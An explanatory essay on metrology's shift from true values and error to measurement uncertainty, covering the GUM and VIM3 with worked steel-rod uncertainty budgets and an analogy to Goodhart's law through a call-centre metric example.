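# Metrology's move from true values to measurement uncertainty, and what it implies for defining Goodhart failure

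## What are a measurand, a true value and a Goodhart failure?

Metrology is the science of measurement. Metrologists define units, maintain the standards that embody them, and work out how far a measurement can be trusted. For a long time they described measurement as an attempt to find a quantity's one true value, and error as the difference between that value and the instrument's reading. Since the 1990s their official guidance has given priority to the uncertainty of the result, and metrologists still disagree about what role, if any, the true value has.

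People who study Goodhart's law have a similar problem. The law concerns what happens when someone optimizes hard for a measure that stands in for something else. To show that this did harm, researchers normally compare the measure with the thing it stood in for, but often nobody can say exactly what that thing was. The metrology documents do not mention Goodhart's law, so any lesson taken from one field and applied to the other rests on an analogy that those documents do not make.

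Metrologists keep their shared rules in two documents. The *Guide to the Expression of Uncertainty in Measurement*, or GUM, gives rules for working out and stating how uncertain a result is. The *International Vocabulary of Metrology*, or VIM, defines the terms. Seven international organisations prepared both in 1993 and created the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM) in 1997 to look after them, according to JCGM's *Guide to the expression of uncertainty in measurement* (2023), the current introduction to the GUM. The JCGM now has eight member organisations, according to the foreword to the draft fourth edition of the vocabulary, ISO/IEC's *International vocabulary of metrology (VIM)* (2026). They are two intergovernmental metrology bodies, the standards organisations ISO and IEC, three scientific unions (for chemistry, physics and clinical chemistry) and an association of laboratory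 accreditors. One working group writes the GUM and another writes the VIM. The third edition of the vocabulary, VIM3, dates from 2008. ISO and IEC put the draft of the fourth, VIM4, to a ballot that ran from 21 April to 14 July 2026.

Calibration, testing and medical laboratories all work to standards that require them to evaluate uncertainty, and most of them learn how from the GUM. At the committee's January 2026 meeting, ISO reported that 747 standards refer to the GUM and 454 to the VIM (JCGM, *28th Meeting*, 2026). When the committee changes a definition, the change therefore affects many people who use those standards.

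### Measuring a steel rod

A measurand is the quantity a person intends to measure, as specified by a definition. For example, it might be the length of a steel rod at 20 °C.

The word "intends" matters because the room is at 23 °C. Steel expands as it warms, so the rod is longer than it would be at the intended 20 °C. The example comes from JCGM's *[VIM3] 2.3 measurand*, the vocabulary's entry for the term. The remedy there is a correction, made by calculating how much the extra three degrees lengthened the rod and subtracting that amount from the measured length.

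Suppose an operator takes five readings in the warm room and the display shows 1000.084, 1000.087, 1000.086, 1000.088 and 1000.085 mm. Metrologists also call these readings indications. Their average is 1000.086 mm. The thermometer shows 23 °C, which is three degrees too warm. Steel lengthens by roughly 12 micrometres (thousandths of a millimetre) per metre for each degree, so the operator subtracts 36 micrometres and reports 1000.050 mm. This figure is the measured value, which the operator calculated from the readings and a belief about how steel behaves.

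The true value is a value consistent with the definition of the quantity, in the wording of JCGM's *[VIM3] 2.11 true quantity value*. Loosely, it is whatever length the rod really has at 20 °C. Suppose that this is 1000.044 mm. Measurement error, in the older and still common definition, is the measured value minus the true value, so the error here is +6 micrometres. Piano (2026), in *An Introduction to Measurement Uncertainty*, a chapter that draws its examples from manufacturing, still teaches error this way:

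error = measured value − true value

The 6 micrometres could have come from a thermometer that reads low. If it showed 23.0 °C when the rod was at 23.5 °C, the operator subtracted only 36 micrometres instead of 42, and every length measured with this set-up will be 6 micrometres too long. This is systematic error, which JCGM defines as the component of error that stays constant or varies predictably when someone repeats the measurement. The small scatter among the five readings is random error, the component that varies unpredictably. Averaging more readings reduces the random error but not the systematic error, so the average of five thousand readings would still be about 6 micrometres too long.

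The laboratory staff don't know about the missing half degree, but they can estimate how far off the result might reasonably be from what they do know. Judging by the scatter of the readings, the average is good to about 0.7 micrometres. Suppose the thermometer's certificate gives it a standard deviation of 0.3 °C, which corresponds to 3.6 micrometres in the rod's length. An uncertainty budget (a list of everything that might be off, and by how much) with these two entries gives a total of about 3.7 micrometres.

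That total is a measurement uncertainty. The main text of the GUM (JCGM, 2008) defines uncertainty as a parameter that describes the dispersion of the values that could reasonably be attributed to the measurand. When the parameter is a standard deviation, as it is here, it is called a standard uncertainty and written *u*. Laboratories often multiply *u* by 2 or 3 to get an interval wide enough to base decisions on. With a factor of 2, which corresponds to roughly 95% confidence if the distribution is close to normal, the laboratory reports 1000.050 ± 0.007 mm. The length we stipulated, 1000.044 mm, is just inside that interval.

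Newcomers often confuse error with uncertainty, which JCGM calls "completely different concepts". The error is a single signed number, specific to this result, that the laboratory doesn't know. The laboratory can calculate the uncertainty, which describes the state of its knowledge. A result with a large uncertainty may happen to be very close to the value of the measurand, and a result with a small uncertainty may be far from it. Suppose the thermometer had drifted by two degrees, far more than its certificate allows for. The error would then be 24 micrometres, but the report would still give ± 7 micrometres, because an unrecognised effect adds to the error without changing the stated uncertainty.

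### Why the true value is awkward

The figure of 1000.044 mm was a stipulation. In a real laboratory, people can only find a rod's length at 20 °C by measuring it, and a better measurement produces another measured value that still has some uncertainty, though less. So the textbook formula for error contains a term, the true value, that nobody can supply.

Metrologists recognize that true values cannot be known. JCGM grants that the traditional ideas of error and true value are "valid as ideals" but describes both as unknowable. IUPAC's dictionary entry *error of measurement* defines error in terms of the true value, then states that a true value cannot be determined, so in practice chemists use a conventional value, meaning one they have agreed on.

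People still put numbers on errors every day. If an inspector sets a well-calibrated one-kilogram mass on a shop's scale and it shows 1.004 kg, the inspector will say the scale reads 4 grams heavy. The inspector doesn't know the true value of the calibrated mass, but the uncertainty in that value is too small to matter for checking the scale. JCGM's *[VIM3] 2.16 measurement error* allows for this by defining error as the measured value minus a *reference value*, which is any value used as a basis for comparison. The error is known if the reference value comes from a much better standard or has been agreed on, and unknown if it is a true value.

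The term "true value" also remains in use. JCGM's 2023 introduction to the GUM describes measurement uncertainty as the "doubt about the true value of the measurand" that remains after measuring, although the main text of the GUM, first published thirty years earlier, avoids the term.

### Goodhart's law

In the 1970s, the British economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy, observed that a statistical regularity tends to break down once policymakers use it to control something. The popular version is broader: when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure.

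A call centre manager wants the staff to solve customers' problems, but solved problems are hard to count, so the manager counts finished calls per hour and pays a bonus on the count. At first this works fairly well, because the people who finish many calls are mostly the people who know what they're doing. Then the staff start passing hard cases to another department. They also tell callers to restart the router and ring back if that doesn't help, and each repeat call counts as another finished call. The count rises all year, while fewer and fewer customers get their internet connection working.

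The *proxy* is the measure that somebody optimises, here calls per hour. The *true objective* is what the proxy should stand for, here solving customers' problems, if there is a determinate fact about that. A *Goodhart failure* occurs when optimising the proxy raises its value while what it stood for stops improving or gets worse. A proxy can be imperfect without causing a Goodhart failure. Calls per hour was a rough guide from the first day, but it did little harm until money depended on it.

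The definitions of error and Goodhart failure are parallel, though this parallel is drawn from outside metrology and appears in none of the metrology documents. Error compares a measured value with a true value. A Goodhart failure, as people usually define it (the formal definitions vary), compares a proxy with a true objective. In each case the first term is recorded and the second is not. Nobody can make the comparison if the second term is unknowable, and there may be no comparison to make if it is ill-defined. The Goodhart comparison requires a little less, because it needs only the direction in which the true objective moved rather than an exact value, but that direction is still a fact about the true objective that somebody has to establish.

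### Unknown values and indeterminate values

"Unknowable" and "ill-defined" are different complaints, and a good deal of confusion comes from running them together.

A value is *unknown* when it exists but nobody has determined it. One example is the length of the rod at 20 °C, to the nearest micrometre. Each improvement to the thermometer would narrow the interval further.

A value is *indeterminate* when the definition fails to pick out one value. Suppose the customer had only asked, "How long is the rod?" Between 20 °C and 23 °C the rod's length varies by 36 micrometres, and every length in that range is a correct answer. Even a perfect instrument would not settle the question, because its reading would change with the temperature. The solution is to go back to the customer and complete the definition.

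How much detail the definition needs depends on the accuracy required. JCGM gives a similar example, in which the definition of a one-metre steel bar's length should include a temperature and a pressure, and perhaps the way the bar is supported, if the length is needed to micrometre accuracy. At millimetre accuracy it needs none of these, so the question "How long is the rod?" is specific enough. Metrologists call the part of the uncertainty that comes from detail missing from the definition "definitional uncertainty". JCGM covers both problems in the VIM3 note on true values, which describes one approach in which the true value is unique but unknowable and another in which an incomplete definition leaves a set of true values.

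The call centre has both problems too. The number of Tuesday's 400 callers who had a working connection by the evening is definite, and the manager doesn't know it but could find out, at some expense, by ringing them all. Now suppose an agent talked a caller out of claiming a refund she was due, and she hung up cheerful. Ringing her back won't settle whether the agent solved her problem, because nobody has defined "solving customers' problems" precisely enough. The manager has to decide what the phrase covers, much as the laboratory's customer has to name a temperature. The manager's decision is probably harder, because twenty degrees is a convention and few people mind which temperature is chosen, whereas a ruling on the refund changes what the call centre is for.

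A measurement error and a difference in what is being measured can produce the same disagreement. If two careful laboratories report lengths 30 micrometres apart for the same rod, one may have a bad instrument, or each may have measured correctly at a different temperature. Nobody can tell which from the two numbers alone. Similarly, if two managers disagree about whether the service got worse last year, one may have the facts wrong, or they may mean different things by "service".

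## Why did metrologists stop starting from error against a true value?

Metrologists changed their starting point mainly because they had no agreed way to combine errors. Starting from error, the measured value minus the true value, requires estimating how large its random and systematic parts might be. By the 1970s metrologists had a well-tested statistical treatment for the random part but not for the systematic part, and laboratories combined the two by rules that gave incompatible answers.

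### Adding up errors before 1977

Suppose an operator measures a steel rod about 50 mm long ten times, and the readings have a standard deviation of 1.9 micrometres (µm). Statistical methods that go back to Gauss and Laplace handle this scatter well. The average of the ten readings has a standard deviation of 1.9/√10, or 0.6 µm, and the operator can use it to build a 95% confidence interval. The 95% is a frequency, meaning that if the operator repeated the whole procedure many times, about 95% of the intervals would contain the value aimed at.

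Now suppose the instrument reads slightly long, by the same amount every time. This offset doesn't vary between repeated measurements, so it has no frequency distribution. The operator has only the maker's assurance that the instrument is right to within, say, 1 µm. De Courtenay and Grégis (2017), in *The Evaluation of Measurement Uncertainties and its Epistemological Ramifications*, identify this as the obstacle for the older statistics. Limits like the maker's are not a probability statement, so the operator can't use the rules of probability to combine them with the 0.6 µm.

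Laboratories had to combine random and systematic errors anyway, because many customers want one figure. Suppose the operator also knows the rod's temperature only to within 2 °C, which could change its length by up to 1.15 µm. A cautious laboratory would add the worst cases: 1.2 µm for the scatter (two standard deviations of the average), 1.0 µm for the instrument and 1.15 µm for the temperature, or ±3.35 µm in all. A second laboratory might take the square root of the sum of the squares of these figures and report ±1.9 µm. A third might refuse to combine the two kinds of error and report ±1.2 µm random and ±2.15 µm systematic. All three took the same readings with the same instrument, but a buyer comparing their certificates would conclude that some measured much better than others.

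The laboratories in this example are invented, but real ones worked the same way. *An Annotated Bibliography on Accuracy in Measurement* (Cali and Marsh, 1983) describes a 1973 code of practice from Britain's National Physical Laboratory that sorted uncertainties into random and systematic and gave procedures for combining them within each category. Adding up worst cases had also been common. *Some second thoughts on error statements* (Muller, 1978) reports that this method was losing favour, chiefly because it gave unrealistically wide intervals ("who could sell such a product"). Muller, who worked at the International Bureau of Weights and Measures (BIPM) near Paris, also had a better objection, which was that wide margins hide undiscovered errors. If two laboratories both claim ±3.35 µm, a difference of 4 µm between their results looks harmless and nobody investigates it.

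Muller also doubted that anyone could reliably sort errors into random and systematic, and quoted a colleague's remark that "some errors are random for one person and systematic for another". A calibration laboratory may average ten readings to certify the length of a gauge. The scatter left in that average is a random error for the laboratory, but it becomes a systematic error for everyone who uses the gauge, because they all rely on the same certified figure and so have the same fixed offset. A rule that handles random and systematic errors differently will therefore handle this error differently depending on who does the calculation.

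### From a questionnaire to the GUM

In 1977 the International Committee for Weights and Measures (CIPM), the highest authority in metrology, asked BIPM to work with the national laboratories and recommend a solution. The foreword to JCGM's *Evaluation of measurement data* (2008), the current printing of the GUM, gives the history. BIPM sent a detailed questionnaire to 32 national laboratories, and 21 had replied by early 1979. Almost all of them wanted an internationally accepted procedure, but they did not agree on what it should be. BIPM's report on the replies, which Cali and Marsh quote, said that most participants seemed "to have no final opinion on most of the problems raised". BIPM thought this made it a good time to propose answers.

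In October 1980, experts from 11 national laboratories wrote Recommendation INC-1. They sorted the components of uncertainty by how they were evaluated, no longer by what caused them. Category A components are evaluated by statistical methods, and category B components "by other means". Each category B component gets a number that may be treated like a variance (the square of a standard deviation). The experts recommended combining all the components by the usual rule for variances and expressing the result as a standard deviation. Anyone who multiplies it by a factor to get a wider margin must state the factor. The experts advised against the phrase "systematic uncertainty", and neither "error" nor "true value" appears in the recommendation's five short paragraphs.

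In 1981 CIPM said only that the proposals "might form the basis of an eventual agreement", and asked BIPM to try them out in international comparisons and report back after two or three years. In 1986 it went further and asked everyone taking part in its own comparisons to give one combined uncertainty, at one standard deviation. It had meanwhile given the standards organisation ISO, which was closer to industry and commerce, the job of writing a full guide. The American standards institute NIST adopted the approach in October 1992, before the guide was out. The guide, known as the GUM, came out in 1993, and ISO reprinted it in 1995. The version in use today is the 1995 text with minor corrections, according to Bich, who convened the working group that maintains it.

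Pavese (2008), in *Subjectively- vs. Objectively-Based Uncertainty Evaluation in Metrology and Testing*, gives a more philosophical reason for the change. Metrologists called the true value unknowable, yet they needed it to quantify systematic error, and Pavese thinks this contradiction ultimately prompted the reform. It probably did matter to some of the people involved. But the recommendations of 1980, 1981 and 1986 are about comparing results and adding components, and they contain no objection to true values. That objection came with the GUM, mostly in its annexes.

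### How the GUM method works

The operator starts by defining the measurand and writing a *measurement model*, an equation that gives the measurand in terms of every input that matters at the accuracy required. For the rod it could be:

L = R + C − L₀ × α × (t − 20 °C)

L is the rod's length at 20 °C, R is the average reading, and C is a correction from the instrument's calibration certificate. The last term removes the thermal expansion. It contains the nominal length L₀ (50 mm), steel's expansion coefficient α and the rod's temperature t.

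Next the operator estimates each input and applies the corrections. JCGM discourages leaving a known effect uncorrected and quoting a larger uncertainty to cover it. After a correction, the method assumes that the remaining error from that effect has an expected value of zero. The correction is still imperfectly known, so it adds its own uncertainty.

The operator then gives every input a standard uncertainty in one of two ways. A *Type A evaluation* uses the statistics of repeated readings, as in the 0.6 µm above. A *Type B evaluation* uses any other information the operator has, such as certificates, handbooks, manufacturers' specifications, earlier data and experience. If a certificate gives an uncertainty at two standard deviations, the operator divides by two. A machinist might say there is a fifty-fifty chance that a part is between 10.07 and 10.15 mm long. The middle half of a normal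 distribution lies within about two thirds of a standard deviation of the centre, so the machinist's ±0.04 mm corresponds to a standard uncertainty of about 0.06 mm.

Often the operator knows only that a quantity lies within ±a of some central value. JCGM then advises treating every value between the limits as equally probable, which gives a *rectangular distribution*. Its variance is the average of x² between −a and +a, or a²/3, so the standard uncertainty is a/√3, about 0.58a.

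The frequency statistics of the 1970s did not allow this step, because the instrument's offset is one fixed number and a frequentist can't give a fixed number a distribution. JCGM can, because it takes probability to be a degree of belief. It explains the idea with a bet in which a rational person believes in an event to degree 0.5 if they are indifferent between winning a small sum when it happens and winning the same sum when it doesn't. People can have degrees of belief about a fixed number, so the distribution describes what the operator knows about the offset. Like any distribution with a finite spread, it has a variance, and the variances of independent quantities add whatever the shapes of their distributions. The variance for a systematic effect can therefore be added to the variance for the scatter.

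That sum is the *law of propagation of uncertainty*. For a measurand y calculated from independent inputs x₁, x₂ and so on, it is:

u²(y) = c₁² u²(x₁) + c₂² u²(x₂) + …

Each *u* is a standard uncertainty. Each *c* is a sensitivity coefficient, the partial derivative ∂f/∂x, which is the rate at which the result changes with that input. A small deviation in y is roughly the sum of the input deviations, each multiplied by its *c*. If the inputs are independent, squaring that sum and taking the expected value eliminates the cross terms and leaves the formula.

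If the inputs are not independent, the cross terms stay and can be large. In one of JCGM's examples, a laboratory calibrates ten 1,000-ohm resistors against the same standard, whose uncertainty is 0.1 ohm, and connects them in series. The simple formula gives an uncertainty of 0.32 ohm for the total resistance. But an error in the standard shifts all ten calibrated values in the same direction, so the correct uncertainty is 1 ohm.

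The formula works for standard deviations and fixed multiples of them, but not for 95% intervals unless all the distributions are normal, which Muller thought physicists often ignored. This is a good reason to do all the calculations in standard deviations and widen the interval only at the end. The operator then multiplies the combined standard uncertainty by a coverage factor *k*, usually 2 or 3, to get the *expanded uncertainty*. Going from *k* = 2 to *k* = 3 raises the confidence from about 95% to about 99%, if the distribution is roughly normal and there are enough data. Anyone using the result in a further calculation can divide by *k* to recover the standard uncertainty.

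### A budget for the 50 mm rod

The ten readings give the average a standard uncertainty of 0.6 µm. This time the instrument has a calibration certificate, which gives an uncertainty of 1.0 µm at k = 2, or a standard uncertainty of 0.5 µm.

For the temperature, the operator knows only that the rod is within 2 °C of the intended 20 °C. The best estimate is 20 °C itself, so the thermal correction is zero, but its uncertainty isn't. Dividing 2 °C by √3 gives a standard uncertainty of 1.15 °C. Steel expands by 11.5 × 10⁻⁶ of its length per degree, so a 50 mm rod grows by 0.575 µm per degree, and that is the sensitivity coefficient. The product is about 0.66 µm. (The coefficient α is uncertain too, but with the temperature estimated at exactly 20 °C a small change in α doesn't alter the result, so to first order it contributes nothing.)

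| Source | What the operator knows | Type | Standard uncertainty (µm) | Square (µm²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeatability | Ten readings, standard deviation 1.9 µm | A | 0.60 | 0.36 |
| Calibration | Certificate: 1.0 µm at k = 2 | B | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Temperature | Within ±2 °C, rectangular | B | 0.66 | 0.44 |
| Combined | | | 1.02 | 1.05 |

The square root of 1.05 µm² is about 1.02 µm. With k = 2, the operator reports the length with an expanded uncertainty of about 2.0 µm, well below the ±3.35 µm from adding worst cases.

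The operator can also use the budget to decide which source of uncertainty to reduce. Taking a thousand readings instead of ten would cut the repeatability entry to 0.06 µm, but the total would fall only to 0.83 µm. Halving the temperature band to ±1 °C would lower the total to 0.85 µm, probably with much less effort.

The operator never used the true length of the rod as an input, only ten readings, a certificate, a coefficient from a handbook and a judgement about how warm the room might be. This makes the GUM attractive as a precedent for people who study Goodhart's law and have no true objective to compare a proxy with, though metrologists do not draw this parallel. But the operator had a good deal of outside knowledge about how far the reading could stray. The call centre manager who counts finished calls has no calibration certificate for calls per hour and no handbook that gives the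 rate at which a bonus makes staff hang up early.

Two of the Type B choices may look arbitrary. Muller dismissed the rectangular distribution, which others had already proposed, as "an artificial device suggested in desperation". If complete ignorance of x made every value of x equally probable, it should also make every value of x² equally probable, and both can't be true. JCGM argues only that an operator who knows nothing except the limits can't do much else, and should collect more data if the entry turns out to be large. The choice matters only moderately for the rod. A triangular distribution, which makes temperatures near 20 °C more likely, would reduce the temperature entry to 0.47 µm and the total to 0.91 µm.

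A standard deviation calculated from only ten readings is itself uncertain by 24%, so the repeatability entry of 0.60 µm could easily be 0.5 or 0.7. Although the certificate and the temperature limits also rest on somebody's judgement, JCGM points out that a Type B figure like these may well be better known than one calculated from so few readings.

Statisticians had a more basic complaint, that the operator gets the Type A entry from frequencies and the Type B entries from degrees of belief, then adds them as if they were the same thing. De Courtenay and Grégis quote the statistician Gleser, who wrote in 1998 that neither frequentists nor Bayesians, who treat all probability as degree of belief and update it as data come in, could fully endorse the mixture. Many metrologists have since concluded that the Type A entry should be Bayesian too, and a 2008 supplement to the GUM treats it that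 way. The complaint about what the total means is fair, but the Bayesian calculation hardly changes this budget. With ten readings and the usual assumption of no prior information, it raises the repeatability entry from 0.60 to 0.68 µm and the total from 1.02 to 1.07 µm.

### The true value in the text of the GUM

JCGM discusses the true value in several places, and its remarks are milder than the GUM's reputation suggests.

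The Guide to the Expression of Uncertainty in Measurement (GUM) compares its definition of uncertainty, in clause 2.2.4, with one from the 1984 edition of the international metrology vocabulary, which described uncertainty as an estimate of the range within which the true value lies. The GUM calls its own definition "operational" because it concerns the result and the evaluated uncertainty, both of which the operator has. But it also calls the definition "not inconsistent" with the older one, and adds that people evaluate each component of uncertainty from the same data whichever concept they prefer.

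According to clause D.3.5, the reason for avoiding the term "true value" is that "true" is redundant. A measurand is already a particular, specified quantity, so "the value of the measurand" means the same as "the true value of the measurand".

One can call the word "true" redundant and still accept that a true value exists. "The true height of the Eiffel Tower" and "the height of the Eiffel Tower" refer to the same height, and the redundancy argument needs that height to exist, since otherwise neither phrase would refer to anything. The GUM also states in clause 3.1.1 that the objective of a measurement is to determine the value of the measurand, which it treats as equivalent to the true value. That objective would be hard to explain if the GUM had abolished true values.

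D.3.5 ends by adding that a unique true value is "only an idealized concept", because no definition is complete enough to single out exactly one value. This doubt about how many true values there are doesn't follow from the point about redundancy, and the two fit together a little awkwardly in one clause.

JCGM's strongest wording is in clause E.5.1, where it writes that its approach "uncouples the often confusing connection" between uncertainty and the unknowable true value and error. The next two clauses show that this doesn't change the numbers. If an operator keeps the old view and writes each input as a fixed true value plus an error, the variance of the input equals the variance of the error, because a fixed value has no variance. The propagation formula therefore gives the same answer. For the rod, one operator may think of the 0.66 µm as the spread of possible errors due to temperature,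 and another as the spread of lengths they could reasonably attribute to the rod, but both get 1.02 µm.

JCGM says this result holds only if both operators treat probability as degree of belief. A strict frequentist who starts from errors still can't assign a variance to a fixed offset, which is the problem the laboratories had in 1977. So the new interpretation of probability solved the laboratories' problem. Metrologists could have adopted it, kept talking about true values, and arrived at the same uncertainty budgets.

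JCGM says that dropping the term removes the confusion between error and uncertainty. Mari, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *What is measurement uncertainty?*, see another advantage in the definition not explicitly mentioning true values, which is that it can be accepted both by people who think measurement aims at a true value and by people who deny that true values exist. This was surely useful for a document that seven international organisations had to sponsor, but it left the disagreement about true values unresolved. Ehrlich (2014), in *Terminological Aspects of the Guide to the Expression of Uncertainty in Measurement*, observes that true value and error remain key concepts in the GUM, especially in relation to the objective of measurement. Pavese objects that the GUM's corrections still rely on a value nobody can know.

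The uncoupling limits what an uncertainty statement can establish, as the drifting thermometer example showed. A small uncertainty indicates only that the result is near "the best value that is consistent with presently available knowledge" (clause D.5.1).

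## What did the 2008 vocabulary say about true values?

The third edition of the vocabulary, VIM3, kept the term "true value" in 2008, although people often say wrongly that metrologists abolished true values that year. VIM3 has an entry for the term and uses it to define accuracy. The GUM could avoid the term by calling "true" redundant, but a vocabulary has to define the words its readers use. In the introduction, JCGM explains that it kept the term "because of common usage and the importance of the concept" (quoted from OIML's *International Vocabulary of Metrology*, 2012, which reprints the lightly corrected text).

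In the same introduction, JCGM states that the edition gives no preference to any approach. It then describes a change from an "Error Approach", also called the True Value Approach, to an "Uncertainty Approach", whose objective "is not to determine a true value as closely as possible". A reader who remembers only the second passage will mistakenly think the vocabulary dropped the true value.

### From "the" value to a set of values

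Four organisations published the first edition of the vocabulary in 1984. Mari's *Evolution of 30 years of the International Vocabulary of Metrology (VIM)* recounts that this edition described the aim of measurement as "determining the value of a quantity". The wording changed to "determining a value" in 1993, and in 2008 to obtaining "one or more quantity values" that can reasonably be attributed to the quantity.

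The definition of true value changed in a similar way, but earlier. IUPAC's *true value*, a 1994 definition in the older style, describes it as "the value that characterizes a quantity perfectly", an ideal that chemists could reach only by eliminating every cause of error. The 1984 vocabulary's definition of uncertainty also referred to "the" true value. By 1993, fifteen years before VIM3, the drafters had switched to "a" true value, meaning any value consistent with the quantity's definition. They explained in their notes that "there may be many values consistent with the definition" (reproduced in ISS's *true value of a quantity*, an entry in the Serbian standards institute's online glossary).

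Ehrlich, in *Overview and Rationale of the 3rd Edition of the International Vocabulary*, a set of slides by the chairman of the working group, puts the 1993 and 2008 definitions side by side. The main differences are these:

| Term | 1993 | 2008 |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement | Operations for "determining a value" | Process of obtaining "one or more quantity values" |
| Measurement result | "value attributed to a measurand" | "set of quantity values" attributed to a measurand, with other relevant information |
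| True value | Value consistent with the definition of a particular quantity | Essentially the same |
| Error | Result minus "a true value" | Measured value minus "a reference quantity value" |

The definition of true value changed least. The definition of a measurement result now refers to a set of values, but this is different from a set of true values. An operator who reports a rod's length as 1000.050 ± 0.007 mm attributes to it the values from 1000.043 to 1000.057 mm, on the available evidence. Which values are true depends on the rod and on how its length is defined, not on what the operator reports. Mari and colleagues explain the difference by noting that nobody chooses which values are true, although a laboratory does choose the value it reports.

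Mari thinks the change from "determining" to "attributing" matters more than the change from one value to several. A person can determine a value only if it already exists, but can attribute one without assuming that. On this reading, the 2008 wording suits people whether or not they believe that quantities have values before anyone measures them. The idea wasn't entirely new, since the 1993 vocabulary had already defined a result as a value "attributed" to the measurand.

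### The notes on true value

Most of what was new in 2008 is in the three notes to entry 2.11, on true value. In Note 1, JCGM describes several ways of thinking about measurement.

In the *Error Approach*, a quantity has one true value, which is unknowable in practice, and the aim is to get as close to it as possible. This approach left laboratories in the 1970s without an agreed way to combine random and systematic errors.

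In the *Uncertainty Approach*, a definition never contains enough detail to pick out one value, so a quantity has a set of true values. JCGM calls this set unknowable too. Whoever is measuring uses the available information to assign an interval of reasonable values to the measurand. More information may narrow the interval, but never to a single point, because definitional uncertainty limits how narrow it can be.

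Finally, VIM3 mentions that some people take "other approaches" that "dispense altogether with the concept" of true value and judge results by whether they are compatible with one another.

The note doesn't identify these people, but JCGM's introduction describes a similar approach in the documents of IEC, the standards organisation for electrical technology. IEC doesn't use true values to describe the aim of measurement. The interval it reports for a measurand consists of the values of the measurement standards that would have given the same reading. Suppose a shop's scale shows 500 g for a bag of flour, and an inspector finds that any standard mass between 499 g and 501 g also makes it show 500 g. The inspector can then report the flour's mass as 499 to 501 g without mentioning a true mass. This works well for a shop, but the values of the standard masses also had to be measured.

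Replacing one true value with a set doesn't make true values any easier to find. In an annotation added in 2014, JCGM explained that nobody can know the set, because the measurement model may be incorrect or somebody may make a mistake while measuring.

In the earlier example, the customer left the rod's temperature open between 20 °C and 23 °C. The operator could estimate the whole set by measuring the rod at both temperatures and including every length in between, but the estimate would depend on a thermometer and on a model of what affects the rod's length. If the rod sags on its supports and the model leaves this out, both ends of the estimated set will be wrong, and repeating the measurements in the same way won't reveal the error.

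These are good reasons for never being certain about the set. They are weaker reasons for calling it unknowable "in principle", unless knowledge requires certainty, and then hardly anything about the physical world is knowable. They also apply equally to a single true value, which JCGM calls unknowable only "in practice". The annotation doesn't explain the difference.

The 1993 notes described true values as "by nature indeterminate", which could mean either that nobody can find them or that the definition doesn't fix a single value. The 2008 note separates these two problems.

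Note 2 makes an exception for fundamental constants, which JCGM treats as having a single true value. Note 3 covers the many cases in which the set of true values is too narrow to matter, such as when someone measures the steel rod only to the nearest millimetre. In these cases, JCGM allows people to treat the measurand as having an "essentially unique" true value. When the set is too wide to ignore, the number reported is often an estimate of the set's average or median, according to the VIM3 entry on measured values.

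JCGM places the GUM under Note 3, which makes it hard to classify: it is the best-known statement of the Uncertainty Approach, yet it assumes that the measurand has an essentially unique value. JCGM's introduction describes the GUM's aim as establishing a probability that this value lies within an interval. A supporter of the Error Approach could accept most of that aim and would disagree mainly about how to combine the evidence.

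Ehrlich's slides are also evidence that the drafters kept true values. Ehrlich explains in simpler terms that uncertainty measures how well people believe they know "the (essentially unique) true value" of the measurand. A diagram labels that value "exists but unknowable".

### Error against a reference value

The 1993 definition of error, a result minus "a true value", had two problems. Nobody could do the subtraction, because nobody knew a true value. Also, if a quantity had several true values, a single result had several errors. Suppose the rod is 1000.044 mm long at 20 °C and 1000.080 mm long at 23 °C, and the customer hasn't specified a temperature. A result of 1000.050 mm is then 6 micrometres too long, or 30 micrometres too short, or anything in between.

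Chemists already avoided the first difficulty by using an agreed figure, which IUPAC calls the "conventional true value". In VIM3, JCGM discourages this phrase and prefers "conventional value", which is better because agreeing on a number doesn't make it true.

The 2008 definition, in JCGM's *[VIM3] 2.16 measurement error*, fits the formula to this practice by defining error relative to a *reference value*. A laboratory can therefore know its error relative to an agreed value, but not relative to a true value.

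One of JCGM's examples of an agreed value is a mass standard that people treat as exactly 100.003 47 g. If a balance shows 100.003 60 g with this standard on it, the laboratory can calculate an error of +0.13 mg against the agreed value. If the standard's true mass is 100.003 50 g, the error against the true value is +0.10 mg, but nobody in the laboratory can calculate it because the true mass is unknown. Both figures are errors under the 2008 definition. According to a 2014 annotation, people can use the concept in either way but not in both at once, so anyone who reports an error should make clear what the reference was.

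The new definition doesn't fully solve the second difficulty. JCGM allows error against a true value only when the measurand has a unique true value or a set of true values "of negligible range". The rod with no specified temperature, measured to a few micrometres, has neither, so under VIM3 it has a well-defined error against an agreed length but no single error against a true length. The Uncertainty Approach was supposed to describe this kind of case.

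VIM3 still defines accuracy as closeness to "a true value", but rules out giving it a number. A laboratory can call the measurement with the smaller error more accurate, but it can't report an accuracy of 6 micrometres.

### Why the drafters recorded several philosophies

According to the introduction, the drafters started a third edition because they needed to cover chemistry and laboratory medicine, and to add concepts such as measurement uncertainty and traceability (the documented chain of calibrations that links a result to a reference). But they couldn't define these concepts without running into disagreements about what measurement is for.

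Ehrlich, Dybkaer and Wöger explained the problem in *Evolution of Philosophy and Description of Measurement (Preliminary Rationale for VM3)* (Ehrlich, 2008), a paper about a draft of VIM3. According to the abstract, approaches to measurement developed over time and blended into one another, often without a clear boundary. People with different approaches use the same words, including "true value", "error" and "uncertainty", for different concepts. The authors conclude that a single vocabulary covering and harmonising all the approaches is "difficult, if not impossible" to construct.

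For the 50 mm rod, some people would loosely call the worst-case limit of 3.35 micrometres the "uncertainty", while others would mean the GUM's standard uncertainty of 1.02 micrometres. These are different quantities, so a definition of "uncertainty" that fits one doesn't fit the other.

The committee's procedure also made it hard to choose between the two views. JCGM works by consensus, which Mari describes as general agreement without sustained opposition from any important party. The first draft, in 2004, drew more than 700 comments, and the votes in 2006 drew more than 100 others. All eight member organisations then approved the edition. One of them, IEC, had documents that described measurement differently from the GUM, which it had sponsored with other members. If the drafters had declared either view correct, they would probably have lost somebody's agreement. Mari, who belonged to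 the working group, also recommends "philosophical agnosticism", meaning that definitions should depend as little as possible on any philosophical position.

Some metrologists welcomed the result because it kept the true value. Priel (2010), in *Vocabulary of metrology*, praised VIM3 for maintaining the traditional approach "that was recently threatened" and for preserving the concept of error, which has many practical uses. But Kacker, in *Measurement uncertainty and its connection with true value in the GUM*, complains that later JCGM documents undermined the GUM's view of uncertainty, and VIM3 is one of the documents the paper examines. The introduction to an early draft of VIM4, JCGM's *International Vocabulary of Metrology* (2021), acknowledges that the competing interpretations had made it difficult to write definitions that most people could accept.

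## Can an incompletely defined quantity have one true value?

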